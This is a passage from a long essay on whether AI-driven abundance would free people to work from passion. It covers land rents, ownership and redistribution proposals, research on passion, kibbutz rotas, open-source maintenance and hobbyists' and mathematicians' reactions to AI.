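Suppose people give the two goods equal weight, so that β = γ, and *M* is 100. At first the automated good costs 6 a unit and people buy ten units, which uses up 60 and leaves a total rent of 40. The cost then falls to 1. If people still buy ten units, spending on them falls to 10 and rent rises to 90. If they buy sixty, spending stays at 60 and rent stays at 40. If they buy eighty, rent falls to 20. The rent uses up none of the 100, because it is only a transfer from the people who use the land to those who own it.

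The effect of automation on land prices depends on how quickly people tire of machine-made goods. If extra units soon become almost worthless to them, they stop buying more and use the savings to bid for land. If they keep finding uses for more, automation can even make land cheaper. Song therefore rejects any general rule that AI must raise rents.

The same goes for the computers that run AI. In one version of the model, the stock of computers is fixed, but better technology makes each of them do more. Demand for their output stays the same, so the rent on them falls almost to nothing. In another version, output has a hard cap, people want more than the cap allows, and the rent persists. A fixed stock is therefore not enough to make something expensive.

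The equation relies on the strong assumptions that everyone has the same β and γ, firms compete until price equals cost, and the supply of land is fixed. In reality, a company with a patent can keep its price high, and high rents encourage building. The model also leaves out wages and competition for status. The figures in the example above are synthetic, like those in Song's simulations.

### Whether enough people would want human work

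Imas's forecast depends on the same condition. Hours of human work are also in nearly fixed supply, and people will spend a growing share of their income on them only if they run out of machine-made things worth buying.

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, shows how powerful that effect could be before explaining why he doubts it. His essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), imagines a person who cares much more about machine-made goods than about human services. Unlimited machine-made goods would give this person 10 units of satisfaction, and unlimited human services only 1. Write *K* for the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* for human services. Total satisfaction is then:

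10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*)

If prices reflect what the last unit of each is worth and *L* stays at 1, human services take about 12% of spending when *K* is 2, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. The share rises because machine-made goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing, while a concert is worth as much as before. Human services could therefore come to dominate the economy even if people have only a mild taste for human work.

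Trammell mainly doubts the limit of 10, which exists only if nobody invents anything new. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would then spend nearly all their income on singers. After a thousand years of growth, people spend almost nothing on singers, largely because they can buy new inventions such as cars and smartphones instead. Machines that can do research would speed up such inventions. Similarly, original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because rivals kept bringing out new drinks.

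He adds that enjoying human work takes time. A person who spends the evening at a play gives up other uses of that time, and they give up more as machine-made entertainment improves. Likewise, most people would not go back to travelling by horse even if the ride were free. Human services would also have to compete with other scarce things, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation now total less than 0.6% of national income, half as much as mining contributes.

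Patel raises a different doubt. People who sell services to each other would also buy goods from the machine economy, but the machines would never buy a coffee from a barista. Money would keep leaving the human economy, so its share of the total economy should shrink. He recognises that the machine sector could grow fast without taking a larger share of spending. The number of transistors in the world has grown more than a trillionfold, yet computing's share of the economy has fallen because each transistor is now worth so little.

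Imas accepts part of this. He claims only that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that wages will keep their present share of national income, which is around 60%. Care, education, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, so performers are a poor guide to the sector's size. He also notes that billionaires, who can buy any machine-made product, still pay for handmade clothes and personal chefs. Trammell replied in a comment under the essay that this shows only what the very rich want from the goods available now. In the Middle Ages, too, the rich spent more on human performers than the poor did, but that didn't predict how their much richer descendants would spend.

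Trammell has the stronger argument about the long run, because the history of new products bears directly on whether people run out of things to buy. His historical examples are less relevant to care. A smartphone can replace a singer for most purposes, but it is less clear what would replace a person who looks after a frightened child. Alex Imas, who wrote *What will be scarce?*, conceded in his interview with Patel that nobody has collected the data needed to settle the matter. Researchers would have to find out, for each service, how much more people would pay to keep a human in a particular task. He gave the example of a doctor who only delivers the diagnosis and comforts the patient, while machines do everything else. If patients will pay extra for that, the job survives. But a doctor with so little left to do could see many more patients, so there might be work for far fewer doctors.

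A small relational sector would not necessarily leave people poor. Forethought's essay is about labour's share of income, and Trammell acknowledges that wages could rise even as that share falls towards zero. For a society that hopes to free people from paid work, a shortage of jobs is a problem only if people depend on jobs for their income.

### What this means for post-scarcity and for passion

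Weak post-scarcity allows some goods to stay scarce, so its defenders can accept most of this argument. A society where people compete mainly for sea views and front-row seats would no longer have the shortages that once killed people.

Land is the exception, because everyone needs somewhere to live. If rent rises from 40 to 90, as in the example from Song's model, cheap furniture and meals may not make up for a tenant's higher rent. People who own an average share of the land lose nothing, since they receive as much rent as they pay. Scarce land could therefore prevent post-scarcity even in the weak sense, but only for those who don't own enough land.

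The claim that everyone would work from passion is harder to defend. A relational sector exists because some people want what others provide, and work done to meet that demand is still a job. A tutor who loves mathematics might teach an eager pupil for free, but perhaps not a bored one whose parents insist on a human teacher. Imas himself says that a tailor or a teacher in this future may still be selling their labour to the owners of capital. Starbucks baristas write friendly notes on cups, and the company's chief executive credits the notes with getting customers to stay in the café.

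People with everything they need might take such jobs to afford scarce things, including each other's time. Alfano and Maffettone expect this, but they add that workers who can live without a wage could be much more selective. They could refuse to work for a bully or do a pointless task. That would be a large improvement on most working lives today. Some of the people who stayed would love their work, but many would still do it for the pay.

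Scarcity could also affect people who do want to work from passion, because much of that work needs an audience, a pupil or a client. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an emerging consensus that relationships will be what remains when machines do everything else, and then asks how people would get the relational jobs. If millions of people are free to write novels, they will compete with each other and with machines for the same readers, and most will have very few. Hirsch's obstacle course could return as auditions, prizes and constant self-promotion. Novelists who are content without readers can avoid this competition, but their writing is closer to leisure than to work.

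## The view that ownership decides who gains from abundance

Most households get their share of what an economy produces by selling their labour. Children, pensioners and the unemployed also depend on wages, through relatives who earn them or workers who pay taxes on them. If machines replace workers, households lose this claim on output while output keeps growing. The income goes instead to the owners of what production still needs, mainly machines, land and energy. Even if machines produce plenty for everyone, people who own nothing may not receive a share.

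### How income moves from workers to owners

Suppose a country of 100 people produces 100 units of output a year and pays 60% of it in wages. Automation then doubles output to 200 and cuts the wage share to 10%. Total wages fall from 60 to 20, while income from property rises from 40 to 180. Someone with an average wage and an average share of the property goes from 1 unit a year to 2, while someone with an average wage and no property goes from 0.6 to 0.2.

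A falling labour share doesn't always make workers poorer. If output starts at 100 and labour's share falls from 60% to 10% while output grows tenfold, total wages rise from 60 to 100. But at a 10% share, output has to grow sixfold just to keep total wages at 60.

How far labour's share of income falls depends on whether production still needs people. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model several cases in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. If some necessary tasks still require humans, labour for those tasks becomes scarce and well paid, and workers keep a substantial share of income in the long run. If machines can do every necessary task, labour's share tends to zero. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of computers and robots rather than the makers of AI software, because software can run on any suitable hardware, which makes hardware the scarce input.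 This assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes, and a company with a monopoly on the best software might keep more.

Ownership is also far more concentrated than the ability to work. Each person has one brain and can't acquire more or pass them on to their children. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

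Some owners may live abroad. A country that rents its robots and AI from foreign companies would send much of the new income out of its economy. In the model, this can reduce inequality at home, but only because it leaves the whole country poorer.

Owners don't necessarily need everyone else as customers, because they can sell to each other and spend their income on building more machines. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) use "breakaway" for the point at which savings from machine income can finance all further automation, so workers' savings are no longer needed. Suppose owners save 30% of their income. If they receive 40, they save 12, and an investment of 15 needs another 3 from workers. If they receive 180, they save 54 and could finance an investment of 50 alone. Breakaway therefore removes one reason for owners to care whether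 workers have any money. It doesn't have to impoverish workers, since in the model pay in the remaining jobs can rise even as jobs disappear.

### Support for people whose labour nobody needs

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call labour economically redundant when a machine that replaces a worker costs less than the worker needs to survive. The wage can't rise above the cost of the machine, so the worker can no longer live on it. They quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who compared workers to the farm horses that tractors first made less important and then replaced.

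Korinek and Juelfs conclude that a society should phase out work gradually as machines produce more and labour becomes less valuable. They argue that people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs should stop first, because they give up the least by not working. Many welfare systems instead make these people work in return for benefits. While wages still matter, Korinek and Juelfs would target support at those who need it most, without requiring them to work. This would also help people who keep their jobs, because employers with fewer applicants must offer better pay or conditions. Once labour is redundant, Korinek and Juelfs prefer an unconditional basic income, because nearly everyone needs support and there is little point in working out who qualifies.

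Recipients could still work if they liked it. The harder question is whether a government should encourage them to, since jobs also have latent benefits, such as structured time, contact and shared purpose. Korinek and Juelfs accept two reasons why people left to themselves might work too little. First, a person's work can benefit others. If a popular colleague leaves, the rest of the office loses her company, and she may not take that into account. Mass idleness might also make politics less stable. Second, people may misjudge what is good for them. A man may be glad to quit and only later find that his days lack structure.

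Korinek and Juelfs note, however, that people may find it hard to agree on how large these benefits are, or whether they exist. They also conjecture that a society could eventually provide them more efficiently in other ways. A choir or a sports club, for example, can offer company and a weekly routine without keeping people in jobs that are no longer needed. Their case is weaker for purpose, because some of the satisfaction of a job comes from other people needing the result, though subsidising a job that machines do better won't restore that need.

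### Whether falling prices could replace transfers

Vinod Khosla accepted Musk's forecast of a world without money only if politics permits the abundance. Lichtenberg interprets this to mean that making enough for everyone does not guarantee that everyone gets it. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Khosla predicted that from about 2030 AI will be able to do 80% of all jobs, and that the $15 trillion Americans earn from labour will "mostly go away". He also expects very low prices, but in an essay on the Khosla Ventures website he warns that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces instability. To prevent this, he recommends redistribution and a minimum standard of living, perhaps through a basic income, which he thinks democracies can achieve. Slides from his firm's 2025 summit (Khosla Ventures, 2025) describe redistribution as "a choice in a deflationary economy".

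The opposing view is that falling prices would distribute the gains. If food, clothes and medical advice cost a tenth of what they do now, people could live on modest savings or a few hours' work, and nobody would need a transfer. Musk's forecast comes close to this, though he also predicts a universal high income.

The argument works for goods that machines can make more of but may fail for those they can't. Suppose a worker takes home £2,000 a month and spends £1,400 on things machines can make and £600 on a room in a city, where almost all the rent is for the location. Automation then cuts her wage to £500 and the price of machine-made things by 90%. The same goods now cost £140, which leaves £360 for the room, so she can stay only if her rent falls by at least 40%. In Song's model, cheaper machine-made goods can push rents up or down. A homeowner could struggle too, because mortgage payments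 don't fall when wages and prices do.

A worker whose wage falls to zero can't pay even the £140. She could get what she needs only if its price also fell to zero or somebody gave her money.

Owners of land and other natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, and Growiec and colleagues report that this share has been fairly flat. If it stays there, these owners may not capture most of what people save as other goods get cheaper. However, an economy-wide average is a poor guide to what a tenant in an expensive city pays, and the value of a site is often hard to separate from that of the building on it. Data centres and factories could also compete with housing for land and energy.

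Falling prices would therefore shrink the necessary transfer but not remove the need for it. A tax on scarce land could help fund it, because owners can't move land abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. A government could tax the rents that tenants struggle to pay and share out the proceeds.

### Cash, capital, services or jobs

In the example of the country whose output doubles, wages fall by 40 and property income rises to 180. On paper, a tax of about 22% on that property income would replace the lost wages, though in practice some owners would hide income or move it abroad. The proposals differ mainly in what people receive and how easily somebody could take it away.

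*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), a taxonomy for Epoch AI, arranges the proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income. A basic income gives people cash, but they can influence the companies only by voting in elections. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can vote on how companies behave and collect dividends even if a company moves. Alaska's fund pays these out to residents. "Universal basic capital" gives the shares to individuals, who receive the dividends directly and may be able to vote as shareholders.

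A fund that owned 22% of all the capital would receive the same 40 as the tax. But a tax gives owners a reason every year to lobby for a lower rate, or for a basic income that grows more slowly than profits. Growiec and colleagues favour shares partly because they grow in value with the economy, but warn that people must not be able to sell them, since ownership would soon become concentrated again. Shares are also harder to introduce than a tax, because a government has to buy 22% of the capital or take it from somebody.

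What a government taxes also matters. In Growiec and colleagues' model, a tax on computers and robots keeps reducing inequality as automation advances. A "token tax" on the use of AI models helps at first but becomes useless as software's share of income shrinks.

Trammell and Ho also ask why a government should hand out shares when it could hand out cash and let people buy shares themselves. One answer is that many people would save too little, especially if they had grown up expecting to live on a wage. Another is that widespread ownership protects everyone from a few owners with too much power, but a person deciding whether to spend or invest their cash has little reason to consider that. A large fund may also get better investments than millions of small savers can.

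Universal basic services would extend free public provision to needs such as food and housing. Their advantage over cash payments is clearest for goods in limited supply. If everyone in a crowded city receives an extra £200 a month and nobody builds more homes, landlords may raise rents and end up with much of the money. A public flat protects its tenant from this, but the city still has more applicants than flats and must allocate the flats by queue or rule. For goods that machines can make in large quantities, cash has the advantage of letting people choose what they want.

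A job guarantee would distribute income through work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes using the gains from AI to fund socially valuable jobs, because a basic income might leave people in a "meaning vacuum". Korinek and Juelfs reach the opposite conclusion, but the two approaches may suit different stages of automation. While there are still too few people to visit the housebound or restore rivers, a guaranteed job can be useful and satisfying. If machines could do all such work better, the programme would have to invent tasks, and people usually notice when their work is pointless.

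Jacobs and Imas (2026), economists at Google DeepMind, compare a wider range of policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. They judge each of eleven policies by how it would affect people's welfare and democratic power, whether it would hold up in different economic scenarios, and how feasible it is. These standards can conflict. Giving everyone shares might give people more power than a cash benefit would, but a government with a working tax office could start paying the benefit much sooner.

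A DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 policies and recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and withdraws the top-up as earnings rise. With a guarantee of £10,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, someone who earns nothing receives £10,000, someone who earns £8,000 receives £6,000, and payments stop once earnings reach £20,000. The design suits an uncertain transition because payments rise automatically as wages fall. If nobody earned anything, everyone would receive the full £10,000, as with a basic income. The paper compares the policies using an automated evaluation with multiple agents, so its results are better evidence of which policies look robust in theory than of how they would work in practice.

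### Whether owners would keep paying

Any of these schemes could work for years and then lose political support. Trammell and Ho describe a common worry that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers. Factories and cities brought workers together, schools taught them to read, and they could strike if governments ignored them, which people whose labour nobody needs can't do. As an example of what might replace strikes, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens "kill switches" that could shut down some of the machines, though they acknowledge that a bad design would be extremely dangerous.

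They also think the worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already make large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, likewise argues that governments already know how to provide for people without jobs, and that more productive technology makes this easier. Most Americans don't have a job, counting children, the retired and full-time carers.

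These examples show that transfers on this scale are possible, but they may not show how stable transfers would be in an automated economy. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old, and they support schools because they have children. The owner of a robot factory doesn't expect to end up without property. Pensioners also have allies who can still strike. Owners wouldn't necessarily abandon everyone else, since voters could keep taxing them and most people dislike seeing others starve. But the risk that they would is a good reason to spread ownership while labour still gives people bargaining power.

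The claim that everyone would work from passion also depends on people trusting that their basic income will continue. Someone who fears that next year's payment may not arrive will train for whatever job still pays, whether or not she loves it.

### Frase's four futures and Benanav's alternative

In *Four Futures* (2016), the American writer Peter Frase assumes that machines can do all the necessary work and asks what else would shape society. He combines two possibilities for natural resources with two for the distribution of power:

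| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism | Rentism |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

Under communism, everyone has what they need and does what they like. Under socialism, people are equal but have to share limited energy and materials, so they still need planning and rationing. In rentism, the machines could supply everyone, but a small class owns the patents and copyrights on the designs. Everyone else has to pay for a licence to make a chair, even though one more chair costs almost nothing. Frase thinks such an economy would run short of customers, and that owners might accept a basic income to keep their sales up. In exterminism, the rich keep scarce resources for themselves and no longer need the poor as workers. The rich then have reason only to fear the poor, and Frase considers the possibility that they would kill them.

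Frase meant these as simplified types rather than forecasts, and a real society could mix them. Rentism is the clearest example of the objection about ownership, because nothing in it is physically scarce, and a society with the same machines would be communist if nobody owned the designs.

Aaron Benanav rejects Frase's starting assumption. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he argues that jobs have become insecure mainly because economies have grown slowly, not because machines are replacing people at an unusual pace. But he shares the automation theorists' hope for a post-scarcity society. In the chapter *Necessity and Freedom*, which PopMatters reprinted, he asks whether people could build one if full automation proved unachievable.

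Benanav starts from a society that guarantees everyone enough health care, education and welfare to develop their abilities, and then asks what technical changes this would require, whereas automation theorists start from the machines and ask how society should adapt. In the society he describes, nobody could be made to collect rubbish or wash dishes for life so that others could follow their interests, so people would have to find another way to divide the necessary work.

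Benanav's answer is to share the necessary work. Aristotle thought that some people had to do this work so that others could be free, and that only self-moving tools could make slaves unnecessary. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), almost everyone instead does necessary work for part of the day and is free for the rest. The French socialist Étienne Cabet added machinery to shorten the working day. Benanav also cites the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who estimated that three to six hours of necessary labour per person would be enough. If he meant hours a day, three hours over five days would match Keynes's fifteen-hour week.

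Benanav doesn't think a basic income would be enough to bring this about. He wants planned cooperation to replace private property and money, which goes much further than any of the proposals for sharing out cash or capital. This is the hardest part of his position to defend. He describes Soviet-style central planning as irrational and ecologically destructive, and hopes democratic associations could do better. These associations would still have to decide how many people should make bandages and how many should repair trains, without wages to attract people or prices to show what is running short.

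Frase and Benanav agree that machines alone would not free everyone, but they disagree about how much machines have to do. In Frase's scheme, an equal society is free from toil because machines do it, while in Benanav's, people still have to do jobs like cleaning drains but are free because nobody has to do them all day. Benanav therefore doesn't need anyone to love these jobs. People would do their share of the necessary work because they had agreed to, and work from passion in their remaining hours.

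## The view that passion would not supply the work a society needs

Unlike Benanav's plan, the claim that everyone would work from passion includes no way to get necessary work, such as cleaning drains, done if nobody loves it. It depends on people loving the work that has to be done, but people rarely choose their interests based on what their town needs.

Suppose a town with 4,000 adults needs 200 hours of sewer repair a week, and people who enjoy the work offer 40. The town has to find the other 160 hours. It could buy machines or pay four people to work 40 hours each. It could draw up a rota of 40 four-hour shifts a week, so each adult would work one about every two years. Or it could force people, such as prisoners or conscripts, to do the work.

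If too few people wanted to repair sewers, a council could use machines, pay workers, set up a rota or conscript people. Only using machines would be consistent with the claim that everyone would work from passion. Paid workers would stop if the pay stopped, people on the rota would work because it was their turn, and conscripts would work to avoid punishment. The council could also appeal to people's sense of duty, or to the company and routine that a job provides. Some would respond, but they wouldn't be working from passion either.

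In this example the claim is only slightly wrong. If four adults in 4,000 have a job they would rather not do, nearly everyone else is free to work from passion, and the town can afford to pay the four very well. The objection is serious only if the total shortfall across the town's tasks is large.

A surplus of volunteers for one task doesn't make up for a shortage in another. For each task *i*, write *n*ᵢ for the hours it needs, *m*ᵢ for the hours that machines cover and *v*ᵢ for the hours that people offer from passion. The total shortfall is then:

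Σ max(0, *n*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)

The table shows a town with three tasks, after machines have done their part.

| Task | Hours still needed | Hours offered from passion | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewer repair | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Childcare | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Live music | 100 | 600 | 0 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,540 | 260 |

People offer 240 more hours in total than the town needs, but some jobs are still short by a combined 260 hours because the extra musicians don't want to repair sewers. Timing makes the shortage worse, since a sewer can back up at three in the morning, when volunteers who come on Saturday afternoons are asleep.

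### What people are passionate about

Psychologists have measured what people are passionate about, though often among students. In *Les Passions de l’Âme* (2003), Vallerand, Blanchard and colleagues asked 539 college students, with an average age of 19, to name an activity dear to them and rate how far it was a passion. On a seven-point scale, 84% rated it four or more.

About 60% of the students named a sport or other physical activity. Another 15% named passive leisure, such as watching films, and 10% named playing music. Only 3.6% named an activity related to work or education, such as a part-time job or reading for their courses. Even counting the musicians and the 4% who named painting or photography, fewer than one in five named an activity that might produce something for other people.

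This doesn't show how many people could love a job. Most 19-year-olds haven't had a career to grow fond of, and each student named only one activity. Vallerand and Robichaud (2024) cite other research in which more than half of people had two passions, so a student who named hockey might also love nursing. But the psychologists' definition of passion doesn't require an activity to be useful to anyone else, and most of the activities the students named were not.

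The students spent an average of 8.4 hours a week on their activity, a little over half of Keynes's fifteen hours. They also had classes, and might have spent longer on the activity if they had had the whole week free.

A town also needs people to turn up reliably. Vallerand and colleagues distinguish harmonious passion, where people freely choose an activity and can put it aside, from obsessive passion, where they feel compelled to continue. Harmonious passion was associated with better moods and concentration. But in a study of 205 football players in Quebec, only obsessive passion was linked to whether players intended to return the next season, and that link was weak enough to be due to chance. In *The role of passion in sustainable psychological well-being*, Vallerand counts being able to decide to skip a day as a strength of harmonious passion. That freedom benefits the person but is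 a problem for a waterworks, which needs someone on duty every night.

People can also do useful work willingly without any passion for it. Vallerand and Robichaud think chores such as washing dishes are unlikely to inspire passion, so they ask why people do them anyway. Some people act from guilt or outside pressure. Others don't enjoy the job but choose to do it because they accept that it matters, which psychologists call a form of autonomous regulation. Two studies, with 260 and 392 participants, supported the idea that the happiest people combine passions for several activities with this attitude to chores.

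A defender could therefore make the weaker claim that people would do the necessary work by choice, which is more plausible than universal passion. But most of these chores were the participants' own, and it is easier to choose to wash one's own dishes than a stranger's.

### Learning to love a job

People can also develop new interests, so they could come to love more of the work that needs doing. In *Implicit Theories of Interest*, O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton (2018) compared people who think interests develop with people who think interests are fixed and waiting to be found. Across their studies, those with the fixed view were less interested in subjects outside their existing interests and more likely to expect that a passion, once found, would give them boundless motivation.

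In one experiment, participants who had become interested in black holes went on to read a harder article about them. Those with the fixed view were more likely to lose interest, and the gap was widest among people who found the article difficult, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do You Discover Your Passion, or Cultivate It?*

The popular claim often assumes that interests are fixed, and that everyone has a calling which the need for money keeps them from pursuing. If interests develop instead, good teaching and early experience might lead more people to enjoy necessary work. Some evidence for this comes from schoolwork. Progress Focused's *Growth mindset intervention increases interest in math and science* (2023), a blog summary, describes a later project in which three of the same researchers and a colleague, Elizabeth Horberg, taught students that interests can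 grow. The pilot study gave 175 students a 30-minute online module. Nobody seems to have tried the same thing with sewer repair.

These findings also give a reason to doubt the claim, because if people come to love difficult work partly by persisting through the dull early stages, a society in which nobody has to persist may produce fewer passions.

### Who can afford to follow a passion

In *The Trouble with Passion* (2021), the American sociologist Erin Cech drew on surveys and on interviews with 100 students at three universities, some of whom she interviewed again after they graduated. Rich and poor students alike wanted work they loved, but the richer ones were better placed to find it in a stable job. Their parents could pay the rent during an unpaid internship and often knew somebody who was hiring. Graduates from poorer families who followed a passion were more likely to end up in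 insecure work, often outside the field they had pursued.

Cech's findings partly support the defenders, because a secure income would give everyone some of the financial help that only richer families can provide now. But it wouldn't give everyone those families' contacts, which matter more when many people want the same few jobs.

Passion can also make it easier to exploit people. *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation* (Kim, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) reports seven studies and a meta-analysis, which found that people think poor treatment of workers is more legitimate when they believe the workers are passionate about their jobs. This treatment included unpaid work, weekends away from family and demeaning tasks unrelated to the job. The studies measured what people would excuse, which may differ from what employers do.

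Secure incomes would reduce this danger, because an exploited worker could afford to leave. But if everyone believed that people work only at what they love, they might assume that sewer repairers enjoy the work and see no reason to offer them more help or better equipment.

### Work without wages on the kibbutz

Israel's kibbutzim, which are communal settlements, tried for decades to do without the usual wage motive by giving members roughly equal shares of what the community produced, whatever their job. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), the economic historian Ran Abramitzky studied how this arrangement lasted so long and why most kibbutzim eventually changed it.

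Kibbutz members took turns at disliked jobs, such as kitchen and dining-hall duty, rather than relying on passion to get them done. Many kibbutzim also used foreign volunteers and hired workers. Shirking was less common than economists might expect, partly because members believed in the project and partly because they lived close together, so neighbours would soon complain to anyone who kept missing shifts.

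Equal sharing had more trouble keeping skilled people. An engineer could earn much more in a city, and Abramitzky found that members with more education or more valuable skills were more likely to leave. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, many kibbutzim could no longer offer the living standards that had helped to keep members. From the late 1990s, most of them introduced unequal pay, usually with a safety net for low earners. Abramitzky and the economist Victor Lavy also found that pupils did better at school after their kibbutz made the change, presumably because their qualifications now affected what they would earn.

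Richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep equal sharing, which might suggest that abundance makes it easier to do without wages. Another explanation, from Abramitzky, is that members who left gave up their claim on the common property, so they had more to lose by leaving a rich kibbutz. That reason to stay would disappear in a society where everyone had a secure income wherever they lived.

Kibbutz members had to produce enough to live on, so the kibbutzim were not post-scarcity societies. But the early members had chosen the life, and many believed in it strongly. If even they needed rotas for the washing-up, a whole country probably would too.

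### Open-source software

Open-source programmers, who let anyone use and change their code, come closer to working from passion. But writing a new program is more fun than spending years maintaining an old one, fixing bugs and answering complaints from strangers.

Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to look after widely used code, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in 2024. About 60% were not paid for their maintenance work, and about 60% had quit a project or considered it, with loss of interest and burnout among the most common reasons. Tidelift had an interest in these results because its business depended on the idea that maintainers needed pay, but the results fit the experience of some important projects.

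XZ Utils, a file-compression tool included in many versions of Linux, was for years maintained mainly by an unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin. When users complained in 2022 that the project was moving too slowly, he replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. He later shared control with a helpful newcomer, who hid a back door in the software in 2024. A Microsoft engineer noticed that some logins were taking half a second too long and found the back door before it had spread widely.

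Passion produced a tool that millions of computers used, but it didn't ensure that enough people would maintain it. Larger projects often solve this with wages. For example, companies pay most of the programmers who work on the core of Linux, because they need the work done even when nobody feels like doing it.

### Whether passions survive when machines do the work better

Machines could also take the satisfaction out of work that people already do for love. In October 2026, decomp.dev, a site that tracked hobbyists' progress in decompiling video games (rebuilding their source code from the finished programs), announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that a game of moderate size used to take several active volunteers years. The site's administrator, known as Encounter, wrote that AI had made the work much faster but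 had broken its "community aspect".

The site's progress bars had kept people motivated when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but now anyone with an AI subscription could raise the number. Some people also copied the volunteers' unfinished projects, had AI complete them and contributed little or nothing in return, so Encounter's complaint is partly about bad manners. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* describes the closure as the end of the site's public index, which doesn't have to stop anyone from continuing a project.

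Hobbyists decompile games for different reasons. Those who want to run an old game on a new computer, or to find a glitch that helps them finish it faster, can now do so sooner. Those who did it for the challenge can still do it by hand, but may find it harder to spend three years on a result that a stranger could produce in days. Those who did it for the companionship have lost the most, because they need other people to keep taking part.

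Mathematicians had a related dispute a month earlier. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that a solution is only a means to understanding. When people work on a hard problem for years, students learn from it and other mathematicians develop the new ideas. If companies produce answers ever faster, they may come without that understanding. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

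The declaration is about what mathematics is for, and has little on whether mathematicians will still enjoy it. Gowers (2026), who also has a Fields Medal, discusses motives more in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. He thinks that some mathematicians mainly want to understand and solve problems in order to do so, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. He didn't want to tell the second group, which includes him, that their attitude was wrong. They may have more to lose, since AI competes with mathematicians most directly at solving problems.

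Gowers has already felt some of this loss. His group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove interesting theorems without insights from that research, and he writes that one of the group's main motivations has disappeared. Yet he still considers the work interesting and valuable, which suggests that people can stay passionate about their work after losing one of their reasons for doing it.

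Some mathematicians are more optimistic. In a reply to the declaration, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind said that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed many times, and that a community of people may still be needed to interpret what AI produces. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving original explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned. Mathematicians would then have a professional reason to keep working on results that machines had already proved.

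Chess players have had much longer to get used to better machines. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and millions of people still play. But Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, retired three years after losing a 2016 match to DeepMind's AlphaGo, explaining that he could never be the best even if he became the top human player.

Most chess players, though, never produced anything that other people needed. They can enjoy a game as much as before because its value never depended on its being useful. A volunteer who rebuilds a game for others to play may care a great deal about being useful, and the work no longer meets that need if a machine finishes first. Chess is therefore good evidence that people would still find absorbing things to do, but weaker evidence that they would choose productive work.

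While only some work is automated, machines might take over the work that people would gladly do without pay and leave them with the work they wouldn't.

### Better machines and shorter shifts

Defenders of the passion claim reply that employers may automate the disliked jobs first. Once people have a secure income, they can refuse unpleasant work, so employers must either pay more for it or automate it. In the sewer example, the town needs 160 hours of labour a week, or 8,320 hours a year. At £20 an hour, that labour costs about £166,000 a year, much less than a robot that costs £300,000 a year. If nobody will do the job for less than £60 an hour, the labour costs about £499,000 a year, and the robot is cheaper.

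This reply has some historical support, since farm machines and household appliances took over much drudgery, and most of the American jobs that Robert Gordon classed as disagreeable disappeared during the twentieth century. But a higher price for human labour gives engineers a reason to build a machine without making it easy to build. AI has recently advanced quickly in mathematics and programming, which many people enjoy, while building a robot that can find and repair any broken pipe under an old street is a different kind of engineering problem.

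Other defenders point out that people have motives besides pay and passion. *Post-Scarcity Does Not Mean Post-Work*, a Big Think essay, argues that people with every comfort would still work for pride, power and a position as good as their neighbours'. These motives would probably keep many people busy, but they would mostly attract people to work with prestige or independence, and sewer repair offers little of either.

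The American novelist Edward Bellamy proposed a remedy that relies much less on machines. In *Looking Backward* (1888), a man falls asleep in 1887 and wakes up in Boston in the year 2000. Everyone receives the same income, and most people work from the age of 21 to 45. The government shortens the working day in trades that attract too few volunteers and lengthens it in trades that attract too many. One character explains that the government would cut the day to ten minutes if a job were so unpleasant that nobody would do it for longer.

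Shorter hours for the same income mean higher hourly pay. If a librarian works 30 hours a week and a sewer worker works ten, the sewer worker earns three times as much per hour. Shorter hours also require more workers, since 160 hours of repairs would take 16 people working ten hours each.

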